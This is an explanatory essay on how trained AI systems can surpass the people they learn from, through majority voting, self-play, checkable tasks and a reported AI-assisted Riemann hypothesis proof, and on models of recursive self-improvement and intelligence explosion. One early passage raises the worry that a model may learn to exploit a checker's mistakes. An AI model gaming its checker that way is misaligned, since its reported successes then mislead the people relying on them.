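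Zenil exempts game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, because a game engine can score every game correctly. Zenil argues that no perfect checker exists outside games and other formal settings. But an imperfect checker still provides information. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, a verdict that is right 90% of the time provides about half a bit. Zenil also raises a more serious worry, that a model may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

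Wang and colleagues tested self-training on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, over 15 rounds of mathematics problems. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The solutions also became less varied. Given eight tries at each problem, the model solved 75% of the problems at least once at its peak and 56% at the end. Five other self-training methods showed the same rise, plateau and decline.

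The basic loop marked its answers against known correct ones, so it had an outside signal, and the data-processing inequality doesn't explain its decline. An outside signal makes it possible to keep learning but doesn't guarantee it. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to each round's data coming to resemble the last, so that the model kept practising what it could already do.

To measure this, they fitted a small separate language model to each round's questions and answers, then used it to predict the next round's. If the new text is harder to predict than the old, it contains something new. They call the difference the learnable information gain. In the basic loop, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. When they stopped each of the six methods after two consecutive rounds of low gain, average accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15.

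Their training method also gives more weight to novel examples. It raised the model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 53.6%, even though it marked each answer only against the model's most common answer. This doesn't break the inequality, because the information was already in the parameters. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent tries is right 73% of the time, so training towards the majority will usually make a single try more reliable. If the model's usual answer is wrong, the same training reinforces the mistake. Further training on questions from outside the loop, without their answers, added another two points.

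### What computation can add

Kolmogorov complexity and mutual information don't count what a learner gains from calculation. By both measures, AlphaZero gained almost nothing from training, because the rules of chess and the training code are short. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to the assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power. Such a learner could work out the best moves from the rules alone, but a player with limited computing power would be better off with a trained AlphaZero.

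Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for learners with limited running time. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data *X* within the time limit, and choose the program *P* that makes this total as small as possible:

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

|*P*| is the length of the program, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure that the learner can extract. The other term is what still looks random to it. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict them. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has almost none either, because a tiny program predicts it completely. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, epiplexity can increase substantially through computation alone.

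Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The programs that generated the data were almost identical and used the same amount of computing. Under rule 15 the models soon predicted as well as possible, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they improved slowly for as long as training continued, and extracted much more structure than under the other two. A limited learner can therefore learn a great deal from some simple deterministic processes, but not from all of them.

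A learner can also acquire methods that the process behind its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a model reading a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name, the model must work it out from the clues, whereas the writer may have picked the murderer first and written the clues to fit. Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this example with a program that generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities. The model, which saw only part of the table, learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The program never had to make such estimates.

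This extra structure is useful because computing power is limited. In another experiment with rule 54, models with less computing power did best by learning shortcuts. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the automaton step by step did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. The exhaustive checkers player is an extreme case, since it needs no strategy if it has unlimited time.

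Finzi and colleagues emphasize that more structure isn't always more useful. They trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. The models given the position first had to learn more structure. They were later better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

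## How a trained system gets past the people it learned from

A language model learns by predicting what people wrote. A group can often outperform its best member, and a model that learns from the whole group can gain the same advantage. A system that also learns from the results of its own attempts can go further, because it is no longer trained only to match what people did.

### Averaging out errors

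Suppose eleven advisers answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, summing over *k* = 6 to 11

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* advisers out of eleven. Somebody who follows the majority is therefore right about 75% of the time, although no single adviser does better than 60%. With 101 such advisers, the figure is about 98%. Independence matters a great deal here. If all eleven take their opinions from the same newspaper, the majority is right only as often as the newspaper. And if each adviser is right just 40% of the time, voting makes things worse, with the majority right about 25% of the time.

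A model that imitates many people learns something like the average of their habits. Suppose that in a chess position, 60% of players choose move A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. A model trained on their games gives the moves those same probabilities. If it picks its moves at random with those probabilities, it plays as if a randomly chosen player made each move. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model cannot outperform the best of its sources, assuming that each source is equally likely to supply the move in any position.

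The model can do better if it favours popular moves more strongly than the players did. A setting called temperature, τ, controls this by replacing each probability *p* with a number proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/τ. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and near zero the model almost always plays A. This amounts to a vote among the players. If their blunders differ, the most popular move will usually be sound.

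To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training games were text, with no rules or images of the board. The researchers then rated each model by playing it against the chess program Stockfish, with 100 games at each of three strength levels. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

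The chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 played better than anyone they had learned from, but only at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.001, both reached ratings of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which would fit with the model avoiding occasional blunders. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

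The model capped at 1500 never beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 isn't just random slips. Better players' weaknesses are more alike, so voting doesn't remove them. The data fit this explanation, since players' moves varied less as the cap rose, at least in positions common enough to compare. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

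### Choosing and combining what different people know

People also know different things, so a model can do more than average out their errors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They studied all three by inventing many facts about fictional people and places and simulating experts who wrote paragraphs about them. Because the facts were invented, a model could learn them only from the experts.

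In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The questions had many possible answers, so about 20 experts agreed on the right one while the other 80 scattered across the wrong ones. With yes-or-no questions, those 80 would have agreed on the wrong answer.

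Voting fails when most people share a misconception. Skill selection can still work, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about the law than other people do, so a model that predicts text about the law mostly learns to predict lawyers. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)(*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)] > 0

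Here *r* is how well an expert answers a question, *g* is the share of the writing on that question that comes from that expert, and E is the average over questions. In other words, whoever knows more about a subject has to write more about it. In one simulation, each expert knew only 1% of the facts, but the model got nearly everything right when there were enough experts and they wrote only about their own subjects.

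Because a chatbot learns from the writing of many people, it can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky better than almost any one person can discuss all three. It knows about more subjects than any one of those people, but everything it knows may still have been known to at least one of them.

Skill generalization goes a little further. Suppose one expert knows which town a woman comes from, and another knows who runs that town. Neither can say who runs the woman's home town, but a model that has learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues found this much harder. Their model answered 34% of such questions, compared with 20% for a crude guess from word statistics. It passed 60% when it could write out the intermediate step, which turns the problem into two questions that somebody in the group could have answered. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery,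 where a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had, which requires something better than imitation.

### Learning from self-play

The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had begun by learning from the games of strong human players. Its successor of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. It started with random parameters and repeated the following loop:

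1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*.
2. A search uses the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and produces improved move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself by choosing moves from π, and records the result, *z*, as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty on large parameters.

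The squared term falls as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the other term falls as its initial estimate of the best moves gets closer to what the search found. The next search starts from that better estimate and finds even better moves. The results of finished games correct the network's predictions of who will win.

After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

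DeepMind also trained the same kind of network to imitate strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but imitating people limited how well it played, and AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

Samuel's checkers program already worked mostly this way, but it could weigh only the features Samuel had listed, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network formed its own. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman describes a closely related program, AlphaZero, as improving within a fixed framework that people designed. That is also true of AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind's engineers couldn't have supplied its skill at Go, because none of them could play that well.

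### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Some tasks outside games have a test as clear as winning. A checkable task is one whose answer a computer can verify with little computation, such as writing a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests. A system can generate many attempts at such a task, use the checker to pick out the correct ones, and train on them.

Even without any training, a checker makes an unreliable system useful. If each attempt has probability *p* of being right, the probability that at least one of *N* independent attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 500 attempts are more than 99% likely to include a right answer. Voting might well miss it, because only about five attempts would be right.

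Training then makes success more common. In one widely used method, a model tries the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from those attempts. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

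Small improvements can bring much harder problems within reach. If a proof needs three difficult steps, each with a 1% chance of success, a single attempt has one chance in a million. If training raises the chance for each step to 10%, a single attempt has one chance in a thousand. Successful attempts don't have to resemble anything a person has written, because the checker doesn't compare them with human work.

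All this depends on checking being easier than producing. Someone who looks for a factor of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn will find 83 on the 23rd division, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a proof checker has to confirm only that each line follows from earlier ones, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof. But if there are ten options for each line, someone searching for a 50-line proof faces 10⁵⁰ possibilities.

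As Klainerman points out, a program could in principle find any proof that exists by going through all possible proofs in order. It would usually be hopelessly slow, and if no proof existed it might run forever. A trained model makes the search practical by guessing which steps are promising. Many mathematicians now check proofs with Lean, a programming language and proof assistant from 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for people to check their work repeatedly by hand.

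### What this had produced by December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The answer helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

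The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
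- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
- Every step is valid, according to several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check, which found that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The check also covered a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

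Alpöge and Claude took months to find the proof, but one independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Alpöge contributed a good deal. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Quanta Magazine's reporting of repeated, expert guidance throughout those months. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other mathematicians contributed indirectly. They had built Mathlib, and one number theorist told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

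Alpöge and Claude together did what no mathematician had managed in 167 years. This is strong evidence that a trained system can add something its sources lacked, though it isn't evidence that Claude could have done it alone.

Claude had less guidance in an earlier attempt. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had failed to prove it but had found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined how the work related to earlier research, and another staff member worked with Claude on a Lean version.

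OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, came mainly from scale. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours in September 2026, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing by Klainerman's estimate. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports a claim by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October the company released hundreds more results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres. For those results, people posed the problem and built the model but did little to guide the search.

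### Is it only quantity?

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours may seem more like brute force than intelligence. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) raises this objection to the thesis's own results. Yang defines a continually self-improving AI as one that, once created, can improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. Yang thinks the systems in the thesis meet this definition, but only because "AI compensates for inferior quality with superior quantity". In the final chapter, Yang asks whether AI can ever be smarter than its creators, rather than just doing more work than they can.

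In one of Yang's experiments, language models proposed changes to the code that trains another model. The system ran and scored each proposal, then used the scores to guide the next round. On mathematics problems, the search raised the trained model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best solution from students in a Stanford graduate course. On another task, the search cut a model's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was under 2.1 minutes.

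The same model did better when it could build on earlier results than when Yang had it make the same number of proposals independently, so quantity wasn't the whole explanation even here.

Yang's case that more is possible comes from physics. In 1917 Albert Einstein applied general relativity to the universe as a whole, and found that the equations did not allow a universe that contains matter and stays the same size. In the simplest case, where space is flat, they give

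*H*² = 8π*G*ρ/3

where *H* is the rate of expansion or contraction, *G* is the gravitational constant and ρ is the density of matter. If there is any matter, *H* cannot be zero. Einstein believed that the universe was static, so he added a term to the equations to make it so. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are receding from us, as they would in an expanding universe. "The theory knew something its creator did not," Yang writes.

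Yang offers this as an analogy, not a proof, and its obvious weakness is that physicists had to work out the consequences of the equations. The story mainly supports Turing's point that people don't automatically know what follows from what they know. But it also suggests why AI might be different, since an AI system can work out consequences itself. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms that mathematicians had long accepted, but nobody had managed to derive it.

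The contrast between quantity and quality also doesn't hold once a system learns from its attempts. After training, AlphaGo Zero's network could choose moves without any search. Used this way, it was almost as strong as the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which did use search. The network had trained on millions of games, but it didn't need to replay them to choose a good move. Human experts also acquire much of their judgement through long practice, and people don't consider it inferior for that reason.

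Klainerman raised a deeper objection in October 2026, before the Riemann proof. Current systems optimize whatever score people give them, and he asks what score could have led a system to calculus or general relativity. He compares Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind can solve equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman doubts that a machine capable of work like Abel's could also do work like Galois's.

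The Riemann proof could test this claim, but it hasn't yet. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. According to Williams, the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either. Written out in ordinary mathematical language, it runs to more than 250,000 pages. A much shorter version from 25 November has about 76,000 lines of Lean. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from several AI models, but the draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

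### Tasks without a reliable check

These gains may stop where answers are hard to check. Williams says the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Both views treat testing as important, but they differ over how much can be tested.

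Averaging and selection don't need a checker, so a model can exceed individuals on almost any subject that enough people write about. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that lower temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. But without an outside signal, a model can't correct a mistake that nearly all its sources share.

When a system can check its work only imperfectly, much depends on how long each test takes. A computer that tests a training recipe in 20 minutes can get about 26,000 results in a year, while a clinical trial may take years to give one. A system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would therefore do very well at finding training recipes but very badly at finding drugs, unless it could find a faster test that predicts the result of the trial.

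Quick tests can also be misleading. Yang warns that ideas which score best on small models may not work on larger ones. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. They also have to judge whether the proof is illuminating, which is what Klainerman cares about most.

Where no automatic test exists, developers can have people judge the results. The model then learns the judges' mistakes, as Samuel's program would have learned his if he had rewarded the moves he thought were good. But many people who can't write a good joke can still recognize one, so a model trained on their judgments can learn to write better jokes than they do.

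## When AI that improves AI speeds itself up, and when it stalls

AI design is partly testable, so AI might become better at it than people. Starting from that possibility, I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine, being better than people at design, could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" in a passage reprinted by organism.earth.

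The explosion doesn't follow from the premise alone, because the improvements might shrink. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, imagines a 10% increase in intelligence that leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this sequence designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer. Good needed a further premise, that each improvement adds enough design ability to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

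### Extendible methods and proportional gains

David Chalmers, a philosopher, rebuilt Good's argument in three steps:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step assumes that no disaster intervenes and that nobody chooses to stop.

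To get from human-level AI to something better, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't either, since a more exact copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero.

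The last step depends on the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he finds the thesis plausible. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is evidence that ability can matter enormously at one moment in history, but it is little evidence that it will keep mattering as much once designers have used up the easier ideas.

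The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Scores of 100, 200, 400 and 800 double each time, but their logarithms rise by equal steps. The same series of machines can therefore look explosive on one scale and steady on another.

### Programs that ran out of steam

For decades, programs meant to improve themselves stalled early. The best known were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. AM used rules of thumb to look for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko could also revise the rules. Both seemed to work well at first but then stopped producing new ideas. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many researchers had come to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Animals seemed to support their view, since chimpanzees learn but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee.

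Hall thought this was a generalization from systems below some threshold of ability, much as von Neumann's simplest machines can build only things simpler than themselves. His counterexample was the scientific community. Each scientist forgets, ages and dies, but there is no obvious limit to what science as a whole can learn. If engineers can build a machine equal to a scientist, they can build a community of such machines. Hall still expected a slow start, because many AIs would first have to reach the level of research scientists.

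He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming came early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

The scientific community is good evidence that improvement can continue, but weaker evidence that improvement can speed up on its own, because the number of scientists has also grown enormously.

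### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In his view, intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and most human ability lies in books, tools and other people. Improving only the brain would be like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory, because the parts that don't improve become bottlenecks. His main evidence was science, which builds on its own results but, he thought, advances at a roughly constant rate. He judged, for instance, that physics made about as much progress from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000.

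Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He agreed that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but saw no reason to think it needs a lot, citing AlphaGo Zero's three days of training. Go is a favourable case, though, since the whole environment fits inside a computer. He broadly accepted that recent science had advanced at a constant rate, but attributed this to human institutions. He added that every new person has to learn from scratch, whereas what software has learned can be copied.

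His most useful reply is to imagine AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments. The experiments would hold them back, so progress might speed up by a factor of 50 instead of 1,000, but it would still be much faster than before. Seen this way, Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about how much research speeds up when only thinking gets faster, which neither had measured.

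The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a simple formula for this in 2014:

rate of improvement = effort put into improvement ÷ resistance to improvement

If a system's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and the resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that resistance may grow too, since a system will tend to make the easy improvements first. If effort and resistance both grow in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly.

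Benthall also argues that a system can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself. Once its calculations are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows, it needs more data to improve further. These limits are real, but existing systems may be nowhere near them. Perfect calculation would take impossibly long on most real problems, as it does for the exhaustive checkers player, so there is a lot of room for better approximations.

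### A model with two feedback loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this disagreement measurable. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rather than a direct measure of intelligence. *A* doubles when better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with half the computing power for training. By one measure, the cost of training a model as good as the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026.

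The other main quantity is the capabilities of AI models, *C*, which depend on *A* and on the computing power used for training. Write *Ȧ* for the speed at which *A* is rising. Two feedback loops connect these quantities:

- In the self-feedback loop, past discoveries affect the speed of new ones. They might provide tools for further discoveries, or they might use up the easy ones.
- In the core feedback loop, higher efficiency produces more capable models, and those models help to find further improvements.

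The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, and adding the two loops gives the total elasticity:

*E* = ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*)

Suppose a 1% rise in *A* speeds up discovery by 0.3% directly. Suppose it also raises capabilities by 2%, and each 1% rise in capabilities speeds up discovery by 0.25%. Discovery then speeds up by 0.3% + 0.25 × 2% = 0.8% in total.

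AI progress keeps accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, only if *E* is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. *A*'s growth rate is *Ȧ* divided by *A*, so it increases only if *Ȧ* rises by more than 1% when *A* rises by 1%.

If *E* stays constant, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power *E* − 1. The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes a year.

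| Total elasticity | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls by about 13% | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | None | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | Rises by about 15% | 15 weeks | 5.8 years |

At 0.8, AI still improves AI and *A* grows a thousandfold, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an explosion. Even fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee one, because the automated researchers might face steeply diminishing returns.

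At 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Growth would hit some limit first, though possibly only after an enormous increase. Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, as it does if *Ȧ* equals *A* × log *A*.

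Ord thinks earlier models neglected the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. If every new generation needs at least three months, there can be only forty in ten years, and forty finite improvements can't add up to infinity. In 1996 Yudkowsky described a cycle in which this time shrinks. If AI designers run on the computers they design, and double the speed every two years of subjective time, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, all within four years. But new chips also need factories, which take years to build. Better software can be used in research almost immediately, so recent work concentrates on software.

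### Nine per cent against fifteen

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of efficiency on capabilities > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates suggest that efficiency, staff numbers and the computing power for experiments have all been tripling each year, which would make the return 1.

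They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in training computing power is associated with a rise of about 6.5 points. They assume that an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect, so they set the effect of efficiency on capabilities to 6.5.

Nobody has properly measured the effect of capabilities on research effort. To meet the condition, this effect must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

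The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

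They call this a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure comes from engineers' own estimates and is very likely too high. A twofold gain would come to only about 4% per point. Even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research overall, because labour is only one input.

However, 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. The total gain would also be about fourfold if each of the first eight points added 4% and each of the last eight added 14%, which would put the latest models close to the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

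Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after full automation, when AI supplies all the research labour. Doubling the efficiency with which models run would then double the amount of labour, and acceleration would depend only on whether the return to research was above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' value is exactly 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. If the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

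### The work that doesn't speed up

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28, so it is only about 3.6 times as fast. The unchanged work takes up 20 of those 28 days, so making the AI still faster achieves little. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take 20 days, a fivefold gain.

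By the same arithmetic, Yudkowsky's fiftyfold gain from thousandfold faster thinking requires thinking to be about 98% of the work. But the arithmetic assumes people keep working the same way. Yudkowsky expected his fast-thinking researchers to switch to smaller experiments that finished sooner, which would reduce the time spent on experiments.

Human judgement could be one such bottleneck. AI may be able to run experiments but lack research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that systems improve themselves where something can check their answers and get worse where nothing can. It divides the choice of research directions into judging whether an idea has worked and deciding which ideas are worth testing, and better checkers help only with judging.

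Researchers also need computing power for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 to train the models it released, and the rest for experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If researchers can use small experiments to predict what works at large scale, software alone might be enough. Existing studies don't settle the question.

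Automated researchers may also run out of easy improvements, as AM and Eurisko did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human researchers cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run.

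Data could limit capabilities even if algorithms keep improving. Chan and colleagues report that text from the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own training data where answers can be checked, as they can in much of AI research. In biology, new data may have to come from slow or expensive experiments.

Finally, some algorithms may be useful only to developers with enough computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where *T* is training computing power:

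*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 1,000, adds nothing until *T* also grows. There is evidence that past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. But researchers may have looked for improvements that favor large runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. An AI with a fixed supply of computing power might look for algorithms that use that supply better.

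More capable models can loosen some of these limits by earning more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build better models. This loop is already operating, but it is slower than the software loop, and people can interrupt it. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion was more likely to fail because people or machines chose to prevent it than because of a technical limit.

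### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core feedback loop needs only the abilities that help to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. For example, better algorithms might be enough for AI to exceed people at optimizing code, while other work might require data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry, while progress in less self-contained work remained slow.

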